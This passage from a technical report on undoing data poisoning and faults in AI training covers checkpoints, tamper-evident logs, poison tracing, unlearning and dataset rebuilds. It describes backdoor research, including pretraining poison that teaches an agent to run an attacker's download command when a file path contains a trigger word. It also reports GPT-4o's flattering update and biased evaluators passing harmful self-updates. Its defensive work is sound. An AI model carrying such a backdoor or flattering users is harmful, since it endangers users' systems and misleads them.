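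As in a database, the order of writes matters. All log records up to step 5,000 must be on disk before the program marks the step 5,000 checkpoint complete. Otherwise, a crash could leave a checkpoint that contains updates missing from the log.

### How long to keep checkpoints

A log is useless for recovery if the last checkpoint from before the fault is gone. To choose what to keep, a team must first set a detection delay, the longest time it expects to pass between a fault and its discovery. If the training data is audited monthly, for example, the delay must be longer than a month.

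Suppose a run of XS.2's size saves a checkpoint every hour, and the team wants to be able to undo any fault it discovers within 21 days. It has to keep slightly more than 21 days of checkpoints, because it needs one from before the fault. Keeping every hourly checkpoint for 22 days means storing 528 checkpoints, or 141 terabytes. Keeping one a day takes only 5.9 terabytes, but the team may then have to repeat a day of good training to undo a fault that is an hour old.

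A better schedule spaces the checkpoints further apart as they age:

| Age | Keep one every | Checkpoints | Storage | Good training to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | Hour | 24 | 6.4 TB | Up to about 1 hour |
| 1 to 7 days | 6 hours | 24 | 6.4 TB | Up to about 6 hours |
| 7 to 22 days | Day | 15 | 4.0 TB | Up to about 1 day |
| Start of the run | – | 1 | 0.3 TB | Everything before the fault |
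| Total | | 64 | 17.1 TB | |

The wider spacing matters little for old faults. If a fault occurred three weeks ago, the team must repeat three weeks of training anyway, so one more day adds less than 5%. Even this thinned-out set takes nearly 60 times as much storage as the largest estimate for the log.

The detection delay lasts until someone stops the automatic deletion of old checkpoints. If a team suspects a fault on day 20 and investigates for a week without stopping deletion, its clean-up program may remove the checkpoint the team needs. A team that seriously suspects a fault should therefore suspend deletion first.

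Some checkpoints are worth keeping longer than the schedule requires, including the last one before each planned change, such as a new data mixture or the start of fine-tuning. XS.2, for example, had natural breaks at the end of pretraining and after each of two stages that lengthened its context.

The starting state also matters for data scattered throughout a run, such as one person's posts. If m examples lie at random positions in a single pass over the data, the first comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. Abdullah X calculates that with 20 examples, the replay covers 95% of the run on average, even from a perfectly placed checkpoint. Closely spaced recent checkpoints help little in that case.

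### Checkpoints that mix steps or change on saving

In a large run, each machine holds only part of the state and writes that part to the checkpoint, and the pieces reach storage at different times. If some writes fail, the result can be a mixture, with most pieces from step 6,000 and a few left over from step 5,000. The files contain plain arrays of numbers, so a program can load the mixture without any error.

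A checkpoint that mixes pieces from different steps matches no point in the log. It is especially dangerous after a poisoning. If the bad update came at step 5,500 and the team restores what it believes is the state at step 5,000, a few pieces from step 6,000 bring back the effects of that update.

Borrill estimates how often all the pieces of a save agree. For a model with 70 billion weights, he counts at least 4,000 pieces. If each has an independent 99.99% chance of saving correctly, the chance that all 4,000 do is

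$$0.9999^{4000} \approx 0.67.$$

With 99.9% reliability per piece, it falls to 2%. These reliabilities are assumed, not measured, and real failures are often connected. Borrill argues that connected failures make matters worse. But for the same reliability per piece, they make a complete save more likely, because the failures cluster in fewer attempts. The calculation is better evidence for checking every save than for any particular failure rate.

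Even a small mismatch changes the next update. In one of Borrill's examples, the weights come from step 1,000 but Adam's running average of past gradients comes from step 999. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, the error in the next average is 9% of the difference between the step 1,000 gradient and the step 999 average. Borrill gives 9% of the gradient alone, which leaves out the old average. This error may do little harm to the model, but it rules out an exact replay.

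The remedy is a two-phase commit, a standard database method for getting several machines to accept a change together or not at all:

1. Each machine writes its piece under a temporary name and sends a coordinator the step number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.
2. If every piece arrives in time and the step numbers agree, the coordinator writes a final file that lists all the pieces and their hashes. Only then does the checkpoint count as complete.
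3. If anything is missing, the machines discard the attempt and keep the previous checkpoint.

Writing a file safely also takes more than one command. Borrill's *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the usual sequence on Linux, which is to write a temporary file, force it to disk with fsync, rename it, and then force the directory to disk. Without the last step, a crash can undo the renaming. If fsync reports an error, retrying it is unreliable because some file systems have already marked the data as saved. Reading the file back may not help either, since the data can come from memory rather than disk. It is safer to abandon that copy and write a new one elsewhere.

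Borrill also recommends running the model on a fixed batch after loading and comparing the loss with its value at the time of saving. This test takes little compute and catches large errors in the weights. But the loss does not depend on the optimizer state, so the test would miss the stale average in the earlier example, which only hashes that cover the whole state can catch.

Saving a checkpoint can also alter its contents. Poolside trains several identical copies of a model side by side and regularly compares hashes of their weights, which should match bit for bit. The comparison revealed a bug in the checkpointing code, which silently changed the format of some numbers. One copy had the decay rates of its running averages in 64-bit numbers while the others used 32-bit ones, so the copies' weights slowly diverged.

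A hash of the saved file would have missed this bug, since the file was intact but contained the wrong data. A team should hash the state in memory before saving, then load the checkpoint and check that its hash matches. This also covers a weakness in Poolside's method, which detects only errors that make the copies differ.

### Making tampering visible

The threats discussed so far have been accidents, but someone who poisons a dataset on purpose may also want to remove the evidence or plant a second fault in a checkpoint. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint. The job restarted from the altered file, and the resulting model was less accurate.

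A CRC32 checksum doesn't protect against deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum. With SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a trusted copy of the hash exposes any change. But an operator who can replace both the file and the stored hash can make them match. Abdullah X acknowledges this limit in his system, which uses both kinds of check, and suggests authenticated logs or outside confirmation for production use.

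A hash chain makes it harder to rewrite part of a log. Each link combines the previous link with the next record:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$$

Here r is the record, H is the hash function, and the double bar means joining the items on either side of it. If someone deletes or edits record 500, link 500 and every later link change. One link per update would have added about 40 kilobytes, or 1%, to the log of the 2.8-billion-weight run.

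The operator could still recalculate the chain from record 500 to the end. To prevent this, the training system should regularly send the newest link to someone the operator does not control, such as a separate security team. If it sends one every ten minutes, the operator can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of records without contradicting a link the other team already holds. The other team receives only 32 bytes each time and never sees the training data.

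Digital signatures also record who vouched for an entry. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signatures do not replace the chain, though. OpenSSF has considered a file with one signed statement per line for the next version of its signing format, and Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line and the remaining signatures would still be valid. In a chained log, deleting an entry breaks the next link, and if the final entry is missing, the log no longer matches the link kept in separate custody.

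The signing key also needs to be kept outside the operator's control, because an operator who can have anything signed can rewrite the log and still give it valid signatures. A separate signing service can reject any new link that does not extend the last one it signed.

Official guidance now recommends much of this for training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance calls for a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, intended to prevent any single party from altering the data without detection. The original supplier should sign the data, and whoever revises it later should sign the revision, using signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. Every lasting change to an item, even cropping a picture, should have a new ledger entry describing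 it.

The NSA also accepts that organizations may have to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only ledger. A practical compromise is to keep only pseudonymous identifiers, keyed hashes and descriptions of changes in the ledger, and store the data where the team can delete it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. The guidance recommends a registry of model versions the organization has verified, tested and approved, and a bill of materials listing the components of each AI system. It does not specify a log of individual updates, so an organization could follow it and still be unable to replay a run.

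OpenSSF released the first version of its model-signing software in April 2025, and Maruseac reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has added to its own hub since then. The software treats a model as a folder of files, so it can also sign a checkpoint. It works with ordinary keys and with Sigstore, a service that saves developers from managing long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature can identify the computing job that produced the model. Sigstore also records each signing in a public append-only log, and the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* describes how users check for the entry.

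The format for recording how a model was made is less mature. It allows one statement per file, so a model that has gone through many steps would need dozens of extra files. OpenSSF plans to combine them in version 2 and to extend signing to datasets. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of a model's history. Until a combined format exists, teams have to connect their run log, manifests and checkpoints themselves, for example by listing the hashes of all three in one signed file.

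None of these methods can correct an entry that was false from the start. As the Australian Signals Directorate notes, a hash or signature shows only that data matches what its source published, and the source may have published poisoned data. A compromised training program can likewise write a false record and validly add it to the chain. An independent second record makes this harder. A data service such as Poolside's could keep its own signed list of the batches it delivered, controlled by a different team. That team could compare the list with the run log each day and investigate any batch that appears in only one.

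## Finding the untrusted updates and choosing where to restart

A complete run log records which examples went into every update, but the team still has to decide which updates to leave out of the replay. The team often starts with little evidence, such as one strange answer from the deployed model or a tip about a compromised website. It then has to find the bad data, look up the steps at which that data entered the run, and pick a checkpoint saved before the earliest of those steps.

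### Removing the known bad or replaying only the vetted

Under a removal rule, the team replays everything except what it has identified as bad. Under a vetting rule, it replays only what has passed a stated check. The rules differ only over data nobody has checked, which the removal rule keeps and the vetting rule drops.

Suppose a corpus has 1 million documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the team has time to check 200,000 documents chosen at random. The check catches 95% of the poisoned documents it sees and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. On average, the results are:

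| | Removal rule | Vetting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documents replayed | 995,814 | 195,814 |
| Poisoned documents among them | 810 | 10 |
| Good documents lost | 3,996 (0.4%) | 803,196 (80.4%) |

The removal rule discards almost no good data but leaves 81% of the poison. The vetting rule leaves 1% of the poison but discards four-fifths of the good data. To recover that data, the team would have to check the other 800,000 documents, four times as many as it has already checked. Both rules would then give the same result, with 50 poisoned documents still in the corpus because the check misses one in twenty.

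The removal rule is reasonable when the fault has known limits. If one file was corrupt, or one machine produced wrong arithmetic, the manifest or the session records list every update it touched. But a team that finds ten of an attacker's documents still knows little about how many others exist, so a vetting rule is safer there. Vetting takes less work if the team vets whole sources first and then removes individual documents from the sources it accepts. The check also has to cover code and approvals, because a clean batch trained under an unauthorized change of settings is still an untrusted update.

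### Tracing a bad output back to its data

Investigators often notice a bad output before they know of any bad data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to one particular output:

$$\text{influence} = \nabla L(\text{output})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{example})$$

The two ∇L terms are gradients, one for the output under investigation and one for the training example. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the final weights. The score is positive if weight changes that lower the loss on the example also lower it on the output. Papers differ on the sign, but in the convention used here, a positive score means that the example supported the output. The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so practical methods such as EK-FAC approximate it.

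Raw scores are a poor guide to poison, because many clean examples also support the same output. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, look instead at how the scores change when they alter the output. Their method needs one image that the model gets wrong because of the attack:

1. Compute the influence of every training example on the wrong answer.
2. Give the image a random label, and blur, rotate or recolour it.
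3. Compute the influences again. A poisoned example supported the link between the attacker's pattern and the wrong label. With the link broken, its score falls sharply.
4. Repeat this with many different alterations, and flag the training examples whose scores fall sharply in nearly all of them. Clean examples sometimes fall too, but rarely every time.
5. Retrain without the flagged examples.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on each of two image datasets. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while the next best detection methods achieved this in three.

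Detection can produce many false alarms. Li and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Against BadNet, an attack that adds a small patch to an image and changes its label, their method found 99.1% of the poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Deleting every flagged image would therefore remove about 2,300 clean images, or 5% of the clean data. Activation clustering, an older method that groups images by the network's internal signals, found 94.9% of the poisoned images and would have discarded about 21,000 clean ones. A team with the resources to do so should review flagged items before deleting them.

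Which poisoned examples are found can matter more than how many. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the attacker alters images invisibly and leaves their labels correct. Li and colleagues' method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, yet removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When they removed the other 403 poisoned images instead, the attack still worked every time. Stopping another attack, which spread an imperceptible pattern over the whole image, required removing nearly all the poisoned images.

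Tracing from a bad output also works better than tracing from a poisoned training example that someone found. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, tracing from a training example found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked. Tracing from several bad outputs is better still. On a set of larger images under the BadNet attack, the poisoned share of the flagged images rose from 49.0% with one bad output to 66.7% with five, but barely changed with ten.

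All of these experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A language model can express the same bad behaviour in many different words, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on language models.

### When the team finds only part of the poison

In the corpus example, the team's random check found 190 of the 1,000 poisoned documents. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only some of the poisoned data is found. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by adding a white patch in the corner and relabelling them as class zero. The resulting model classified images with the patch as class zero. They then removed a random share of the 500, from 10% up to all of them, and retrained the model from scratch each time.

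Retraining brought no improvement until Goel and colleagues had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images. This is less surprising given that removing 80% still leaves 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. They saw similar trends in runs where only 0.2% of the data was poisoned to begin with, so a hundred examples are apparently enough to teach the model to respond to the patch.

Selective replay has the same weakness, because it also trains on any poison the team failed to find. Even if the team restored a clean checkpoint and replayed every remaining update exactly, the model could end up with the same backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

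The 80% figure applies to this attack with random selection and is not a general threshold. Witches' Brew collapsed after removing a well-chosen fifth. In another test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining improved the model steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. A few examples can teach a model the patch because it is a simple rule, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs depends on the proportion of wrong labels.

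One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did work against the patch with only 10% of the poison identified. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the identified examples, without retraining. It succeeded because the patch depended on a few weights, some of them about 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the rest of the data. SSD failed completely in the cat and dog test, where no weight reached 200 times. Using SSD against the patch also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's ordinary accuracy by about 9 points.

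*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced that damage with a steadier estimate of each weight's importance. Across tests in which anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images had been identified, its method removed 93.72% of the poison, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for full retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68% to 1.41%. So when many poisoned images remain unidentified, editing the weights can remove more of the poison than replaying the whole training run.

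*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) loosens the requirements further, reporting success with 10% of the corrupted data identified. The method never reads the bad examples. It takes the gradient over the whole dataset and subtracts the gradient over the data being kept. The difference approximates the influence of the rest. Developers who want this option have to save the full-dataset gradient at the end of the original training run.

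*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the training data no longer exists. Its method needs only a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. It builds on task arithmetic, which treats something a model has learned as a difference between two sets of weights that can be added or subtracted. It may be the only option when developers kept neither the data nor a log, but it corrects a type of fault and cannot show which updates caused it.

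### Poison that survives later clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a complete training pipeline to test whether clean training after a poisoning removes its effects. They trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Then, using only clean data, they trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer.

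The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. One, a programmer's note about a routine fix, mentioned that a certain file path now triggers an installation command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" was a trigger, so a user could set off the command with an ordinary request.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. In the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Larger models were more vulnerable, with final rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. A trigger made of rare characters, hidden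 in text that the agent reads, reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%. A test with the right trigger would usually have missed the backdoor too, because the attack rarely worked until fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. A pretraining checkpoint can therefore pass a backdoor test and still contain the backdoor. The team has to choose its restart point from the log of what went into the model, and use behavioural tests only as extra evidence.

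The study also suggests how thorough a clean-up has to be. Hu and colleagues trained further models with less poison, using the rare-character trigger. At 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the end of training. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it still succeeded on 1.4%. A team that found 99.5% of the original poison and retrained without it would still have about 2,500 poisoned documents. The 1.4% figure is uncertain because Hu and colleagues did only one run at each poison level, and the attack succeeded on just 0.8% of prompts in a run with 20 times as much poison. They did not test the stronger file-path trigger at these levels.

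The poisoned documents all taught the model a command containing the same web address, which nobody could have known to filter for before the attack. A team that catches the command once can search the whole corpus for that address, then use the manifest to find the steps at which those documents entered training. The search would probably find far more of the poison than a general filter. It would not work for an attack without a fixed string, such as one that trains a coding model to insert a different subtle weakness into each program. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant that kind of behaviour as durably.

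### Updates that pass alone and fail together

Checking each update separately misses harm that comes from combining updates. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had rolled the update back.

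OpenAI published a longer account, which Willison (2025) lists under 2 May. The update had combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have caused the flattery. OpenAI's usual release process included trials with a small share of users and informal testing by experts.

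Rolling back the whole update avoided the question of which change was to blame. A team that wants to keep some of the changes has to answer it. Three changes can be switched on and off in 8 ways, but twenty can be switched in more than a million, which is too many to test. The team therefore needs to test the complete replayed model as well as each change. If the model fails, the team can leave out half the changes and test again, but a fault caused by two changes together, one in each half, will disappear whichever half the team leaves out.

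A batch of data can also be harmful at one point in training and harmless at another. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, describes an early case. About 20 times during training, the loss suddenly jumped. Each time, the researchers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped between 200 and 500 batches, and the jump did not recur at that point. They then trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint and saw no jump, so the batches caused trouble only in combination with the weights the model had at that moment.

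Checking the data therefore can't guarantee a stable replay. Once a selective replay leaves out an update, the weights differ from those of the original run, so a batch that was harmless the first time could make the loss jump, and a batch that the original team skipped might now be safe to use. The team should watch the loss and gradient size during the replay as closely as it did in the original run.

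The check itself may be biased. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated a system that proposes changes to itself and keeps those with a measured improvement of at least 0.05. Each of the 3,000 campaigns had ten proposals, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good proposal improved performance by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10.

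When the evaluator scored every proposal 0.25 too high, the harmful ones appeared to improve performance by 0.15 and passed. At least one harmful change got through in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, which is about the maximum possible because about three campaigns in 3,000 contain no harmful proposal by chance. Raising the number of test cases from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. A bias of 0.10 did no harm, because it raised the harmful proposals' apparent improvement only to zero.

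Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with both the everyday evaluator and a trusted reference method, estimating the bias for that particular proposal, and subtracting the highest plausible bias. With this correction, no harmful change passed in any campaign. The stricter gate also rejected about a third of the good changes when each sample had 5,000 test cases, but it accepted all of them with 20,000. The simulation involved no real AI system, and its reference method was correct by construction, so the results illustrate the mechanism but cannot be used to predict how often real evaluators fail.

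Lonkar also compares important abilities with a fixed earlier version rather than the previous one. If the limit is a 2-point drop, ten updates that each lower a score by 1 point would all pass a comparison with the previous version, for a total loss of 10 points. The third update would fail a comparison with the fixed version, because the score would by then have dropped 3 points.

### A checkpoint from before the first bad contribution

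After deciding what to leave out, the team looks up the earliest step that any of it influenced. The restart checkpoint must come from before that step, because later checkpoints already reflect some of the bad data.

Checkpoint numbering can cause an off-by-one error here. Abdullah X labels a checkpoint with the step that comes next, so checkpoint 750 is the state just before update 750 and is safe if update 750 is the first bad one. Many programs instead label a checkpoint with the step they have just finished, so checkpoint 750 would already contain the bad update and the team would need the previous checkpoint.

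If investigators find a random 80% of the bad examples, there is a 20% chance they missed the earliest one. A checkpoint chosen to precede only the known examples may then be too late, and if the missing one turns up, the team will have to run a second, longer replay. Restarting from before the suspect source first appears in the manifest is safer, even if the source's first documents look clean. If the fault came from a base model the team downloaded, no checkpoint from its own run is early enough.

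Choosing where to restart is easier if the team already knows which checkpoints it can trust. SCOUT (Wang, 2026), a tool for catching hardware faults in large training runs, keeps a record of these. It relies on large runs usually having several GPUs that do equivalent work. At regular intervals, SCOUT gives these GPUs identical inputs and compares short fingerprints of their results. If most agree and one differs, that one is probably faulty.

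Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, so the size of the calculations keeps changing and one test cannot cover them all. SCOUT then works through a list of tests and keeps three kinds of checkpoint:

- The latest checkpoint is the newest complete copy in memory. SCOUT replaces it after each test that finds no corruption.
- The candidate is the copy that SCOUT writes to storage after the whole list has passed.
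- The verified checkpoint is a former candidate. SCOUT promotes it after the whole list has passed once more.

The second round is necessary because a fault can begin just after the only test that would reveal it has run. Suppose the list has 50 tests and, just after test 1 runs, a GPU develops a fault that only test 1 can detect. Tests 2 to 50 pass, and SCOUT saves a candidate that already contains wrong numbers. Test 1 runs again at the start of the next cycle and exposes the fault before SCOUT promotes the candidate. With one test every 20 steps, a cycle takes 1,000 steps, so the verified checkpoint is always between 1,000 and 2,000 steps old.

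SCOUT chooses which checkpoint to restore based on the type of failure. If it has confirmed corruption or cannot reach a machine, it restores the verified checkpoint. If a GPU was merely slow, SCOUT restores the latest one. After other failures, it first runs the full list of tests and restores the latest checkpoint only if they all pass. Wang tested this on 16 GPUs with three ways of dividing the work. Each time, SCOUT rejected the checkpoint that contained injected errors, and a new run restored the earlier state bit for bit.

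Poisoned data would pass all of these tests, because every GPU would compute the same correct result from the bad batch. But a team can also apply the three labels to data. A checkpoint would start as a candidate and become verified once auditors had checked all the data that went into it and the detection delay had passed without an alarm. The team would then have to exempt the newest verified checkpoint from automatic deletion.

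### How much of the run has to be repeated

The cost of a replay depends mainly on where the first bad example lies, and hardly at all on how many come after it. The first of m randomly placed bad examples comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, because the examples cut the run into m + 1 pieces with the same average length. The replay covers the rest:

$$1 - \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

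Abdullah X's exact version for a run with T positions is larger by a factor of (T + 1)/T, because the replay includes the position of the bad example itself. The difference is negligible in a long run. The formula also assumes a checkpoint right before the first bad example, so real replays are somewhat longer.

| Bad examples at random positions | Average share of the run to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
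| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The first bad example is unlikely to come late enough to save much of the run. With 20 bad examples, the chance that none falls in the first tenth of the run is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. The chance that all fall in the second half is about one in a million. With the 2,500 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' smallest test, the team would have to replay 99.96% of the run on average, so it might as well start again.

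The formula applies to a single pass over the data. In a run of E passes, every bad example already appears in the first pass, so the average share of training to repeat rises to 1 − 1/(E(m + 1)). With one bad example and five passes, that share is 90%.

Abdullah X's measurements agree with this. In the run with 2.8 billion weights, the 1,013 examples to be deleted were scattered at random among 20,256, and the earliest was in update 2. The replay therefore started from the beginning and took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. It produced an exact result but saved almost no time.

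A fault confined to one late stretch of the run takes much less computation to repair. In a smaller model, Abdullah X deleted 203 examples from late in training. The replay could start from checkpoint 750 of 1,266 and covered 40.8% of the steps. For 203 examples from the middle, it covered 80.3%. The same number scattered at random would have required replaying 99.5% on average. Selective replay is therefore well suited to removing a supplier's file that the team added in the final month, but it saves little computation when one website's pages are scattered through a shuffled web corpus.

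Faults are easiest to repair when they are caught immediately. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's calculations while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When their detector found signs of a harmful update, the program repeated only the latest step, which was enough to contain the damage. However, many of the injected errors changed the weights while leaving the loss close to normal. A real fault of that kind could go unnoticed for weeks, and the repair would then involve every step since the fault began.

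## Rebuilding the dataset from vetted changes

Before replaying any training, a team needs a dataset without the rejected material. The database method works much better on datasets than on weights because most records in a dataset don't depend on each other. Deleting a poisoned web page, for example, leaves the text of a forum post unchanged. Comparing two versions of a dataset also produces a readable list of added and removed documents, whereas comparing two sets of weights produces billions of small differences that nobody can trace to particular documents.

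Some preparation steps make one document depend on another. Deduplication, for example, may drop a document because the dataset has a copy from another source. If that copy turns out to be poisoned, the clean document must be restored.

### Restoring an earlier version

Teams often store large datasets as tables made of many data files. Formats such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg keep a log of the files in each version. A change writes new files and a new log entry but leaves the old files in place, so two versions share every file that did not change.

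Restoring an old version is quick because it only changes the log. Delta Lake's restore command marks which files programs should read and removes no data (Delta Lake, 2022). Apache Iceberg has a similar command, and another that applies the change from a single later version to the restored table (*Spark Procedures*). lakeFS, which adds git-style version control to stored files, can return a dataset to an earlier commit (a saved version) or undo a single bad commit (*Rollback*).

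The default settings may delete the old files needed to repair a three-week-old fault. *Work with table history*, from Databricks, a company that hosts such tables, gives a default of 30 days for the log and 7 days for data files that the current version no longer uses. After three weeks, the team could still use the log to find when a supplier's file arrived, but might be unable to restore the version before it. Iceberg's clean-up command removes versions more than five days old by default, but keeps any version with a tag, a name that never expires unless someone sets a limit. A team should therefore tag every version that a training run reads.

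A restore can also cause programs that read a table's changes as they arrive to process the same records again. Databricks warns that this may happen because its restore command logs the restored files as new data. A training job that received its data this way could train on the restored documents twice. It is safer to give the job one fixed version of the rebuilt table.

### A rebuild step by step

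Suppose a dataset has the following history, and a mirror site, which republishes other websites' pages, turns out to contain poison.

| Version | Change | Treatment in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | News archive, already checked | Restore |
| 41 | Add forum posts | Copy the change |
| 42 | Add pages from the mirror site | Cancel |
| 43 | Delete one user's forum posts at the user's request | Repeat |
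| 44 | Remove duplicates across all sources | Run again |

1. The team suspends automatic deletion, tags versions 40 and 44, and starts a new branch from version 40.
2. It adds a log entry that cancels change 42, with a link to the original entry, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The original entry stays in the log.
3. It goes through the later changes in order. It copies plain additions and runs any step whose result depended on other data again.
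4. It compares the new version with version 44 and accounts for every difference.
5. After a final check, it makes the new branch the current version.

Leanpub's *Whoops, I Did It Again*, a book chapter on correcting mistakes in event-sourced software, compares the cancelling entry to a bookkeeping correction. An accountant who transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000 adds new entries rather than erasing the mistake. Most accountants would reverse the whole $10,000 and then enter $1,000, because a single correction of $9,000 makes it harder to see what they originally intended. Similarly, if only part of the mirror site is bad, the team should cancel the whole change and add the vetted pages as a new one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a replacement entry identify both the entry it replaces and the replay that created it. This keeps the two histories separate,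 as a branch number does in the run log.

Change 43, which removed the posts that the user asked the company to delete, is easy to overlook. Copying change 41 brings those posts back, so the team has to delete them again before anyone uses the data. The team has to run this deletion itself because Iceberg's copying command accepts only additions and overwrites that replace whole sections of a table.

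For ordinary changes, Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* describes writing to a separate audit branch, checking it, and then moving the main branch forward to the same point. That last step doesn't work after a cancellation because the main branch contains changes that the new branch lacks, so the team has to use a different command, which can make any version current.

### Clean copies that deduplication dropped

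Web data contains many copies. The usual method for finding near-copies, MinHash, computes a short signature for each document, groups documents with similar signatures into clusters and keeps one from each. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, reports that removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the documents, and that removing near-copies then reduced the remaining 12.7 billion to 9.8 billion.

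Deduplication often selects which copy to keep without considering trust. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes keeping one at random. *Olmo 3* describes keeping an arbitrary copy among exact duplicates and the most recent copy among near-duplicates. When the most recent near-duplicate is kept, an attacker could replace the original page in the dataset by republishing it with one malicious line added.

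In the example, the news archive has 500,000 documents, the forum has 300,000 after the deletion, and the mirror site has 200,000. The mirror's pages are the newest, so deduplication keeps them over any duplicates from the other two sources.

| Where copies exist | Kept at first | Left after deleting the mirror's pages | Left after deduplicating again |
|---|---|---|---|
| News archive only | 380,000 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
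| Forum only | 270,000 | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Mirror only | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| News archive and mirror | 110,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Forum and mirror | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| All three | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 850,000 | 650,000 | 790,000 |

Deleting the mirror's pages from the finished dataset would leave it without 140,000 clean documents, or 18% of what the team should have. Undoing only change 42 would not restore them, because change 44 had already dropped the clean copies. That change removed 150,000 copies, but 10,000 documents appear in both the archive and the forum, and the dataset needs only one copy of each.

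The comparison in step 4 should therefore show 200,000 documents removed and 140,000 added. Each returning document replaces one mirror page and can take that page's position in the training order. But the original model never trained on these documents, so a replay that includes them differs from what the original run would have been without the poison. The team has to decide whether to include them before it starts the replay.

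The software has to regroup the remaining members of every cluster that contained a rejected document, rather than just promote the next copy, because the rejected document may have been the only link between them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that relies on such links. Each of the attacker's images resembles the target image but not the other attack images, so the software groups them only if the target is present. In a test with 256 near-copies, including or leaving out the target changed 256 examples in the deduplicated dataset. Clusters that never contained a rejected document stay as they were, provided the team recorded which copy it kept. If it chooses again at random, the dataset can change for no reason.

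This works only if the dropped copies still exist. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes recording the size of each cluster, which helps to decide how often to repeat a document but cannot restore a deleted one. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, is more useful here because it can keep every copy and label it with its cluster's identifier and size. Repetition based on cluster size also needs recalculating, since an article that the mirror had copied now has one copy fewer.

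Deduplicating each source separately avoids the problem, because removing one source then leaves the others unchanged. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) calls this the most common approach, but notes that it misses copies shared between sources. Those copies may matter less than expected. For FineWeb, deduplicating each web crawl separately worked better than deduplicating all of them together. In one old crawl, the 10% of data that joint deduplication kept was worse than the 90% it removed. But even with separate crawls, removing one website can affect what should have been kept from another, because a mirror and the site it copied can appear in the same crawl.

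### Which steps have to run again

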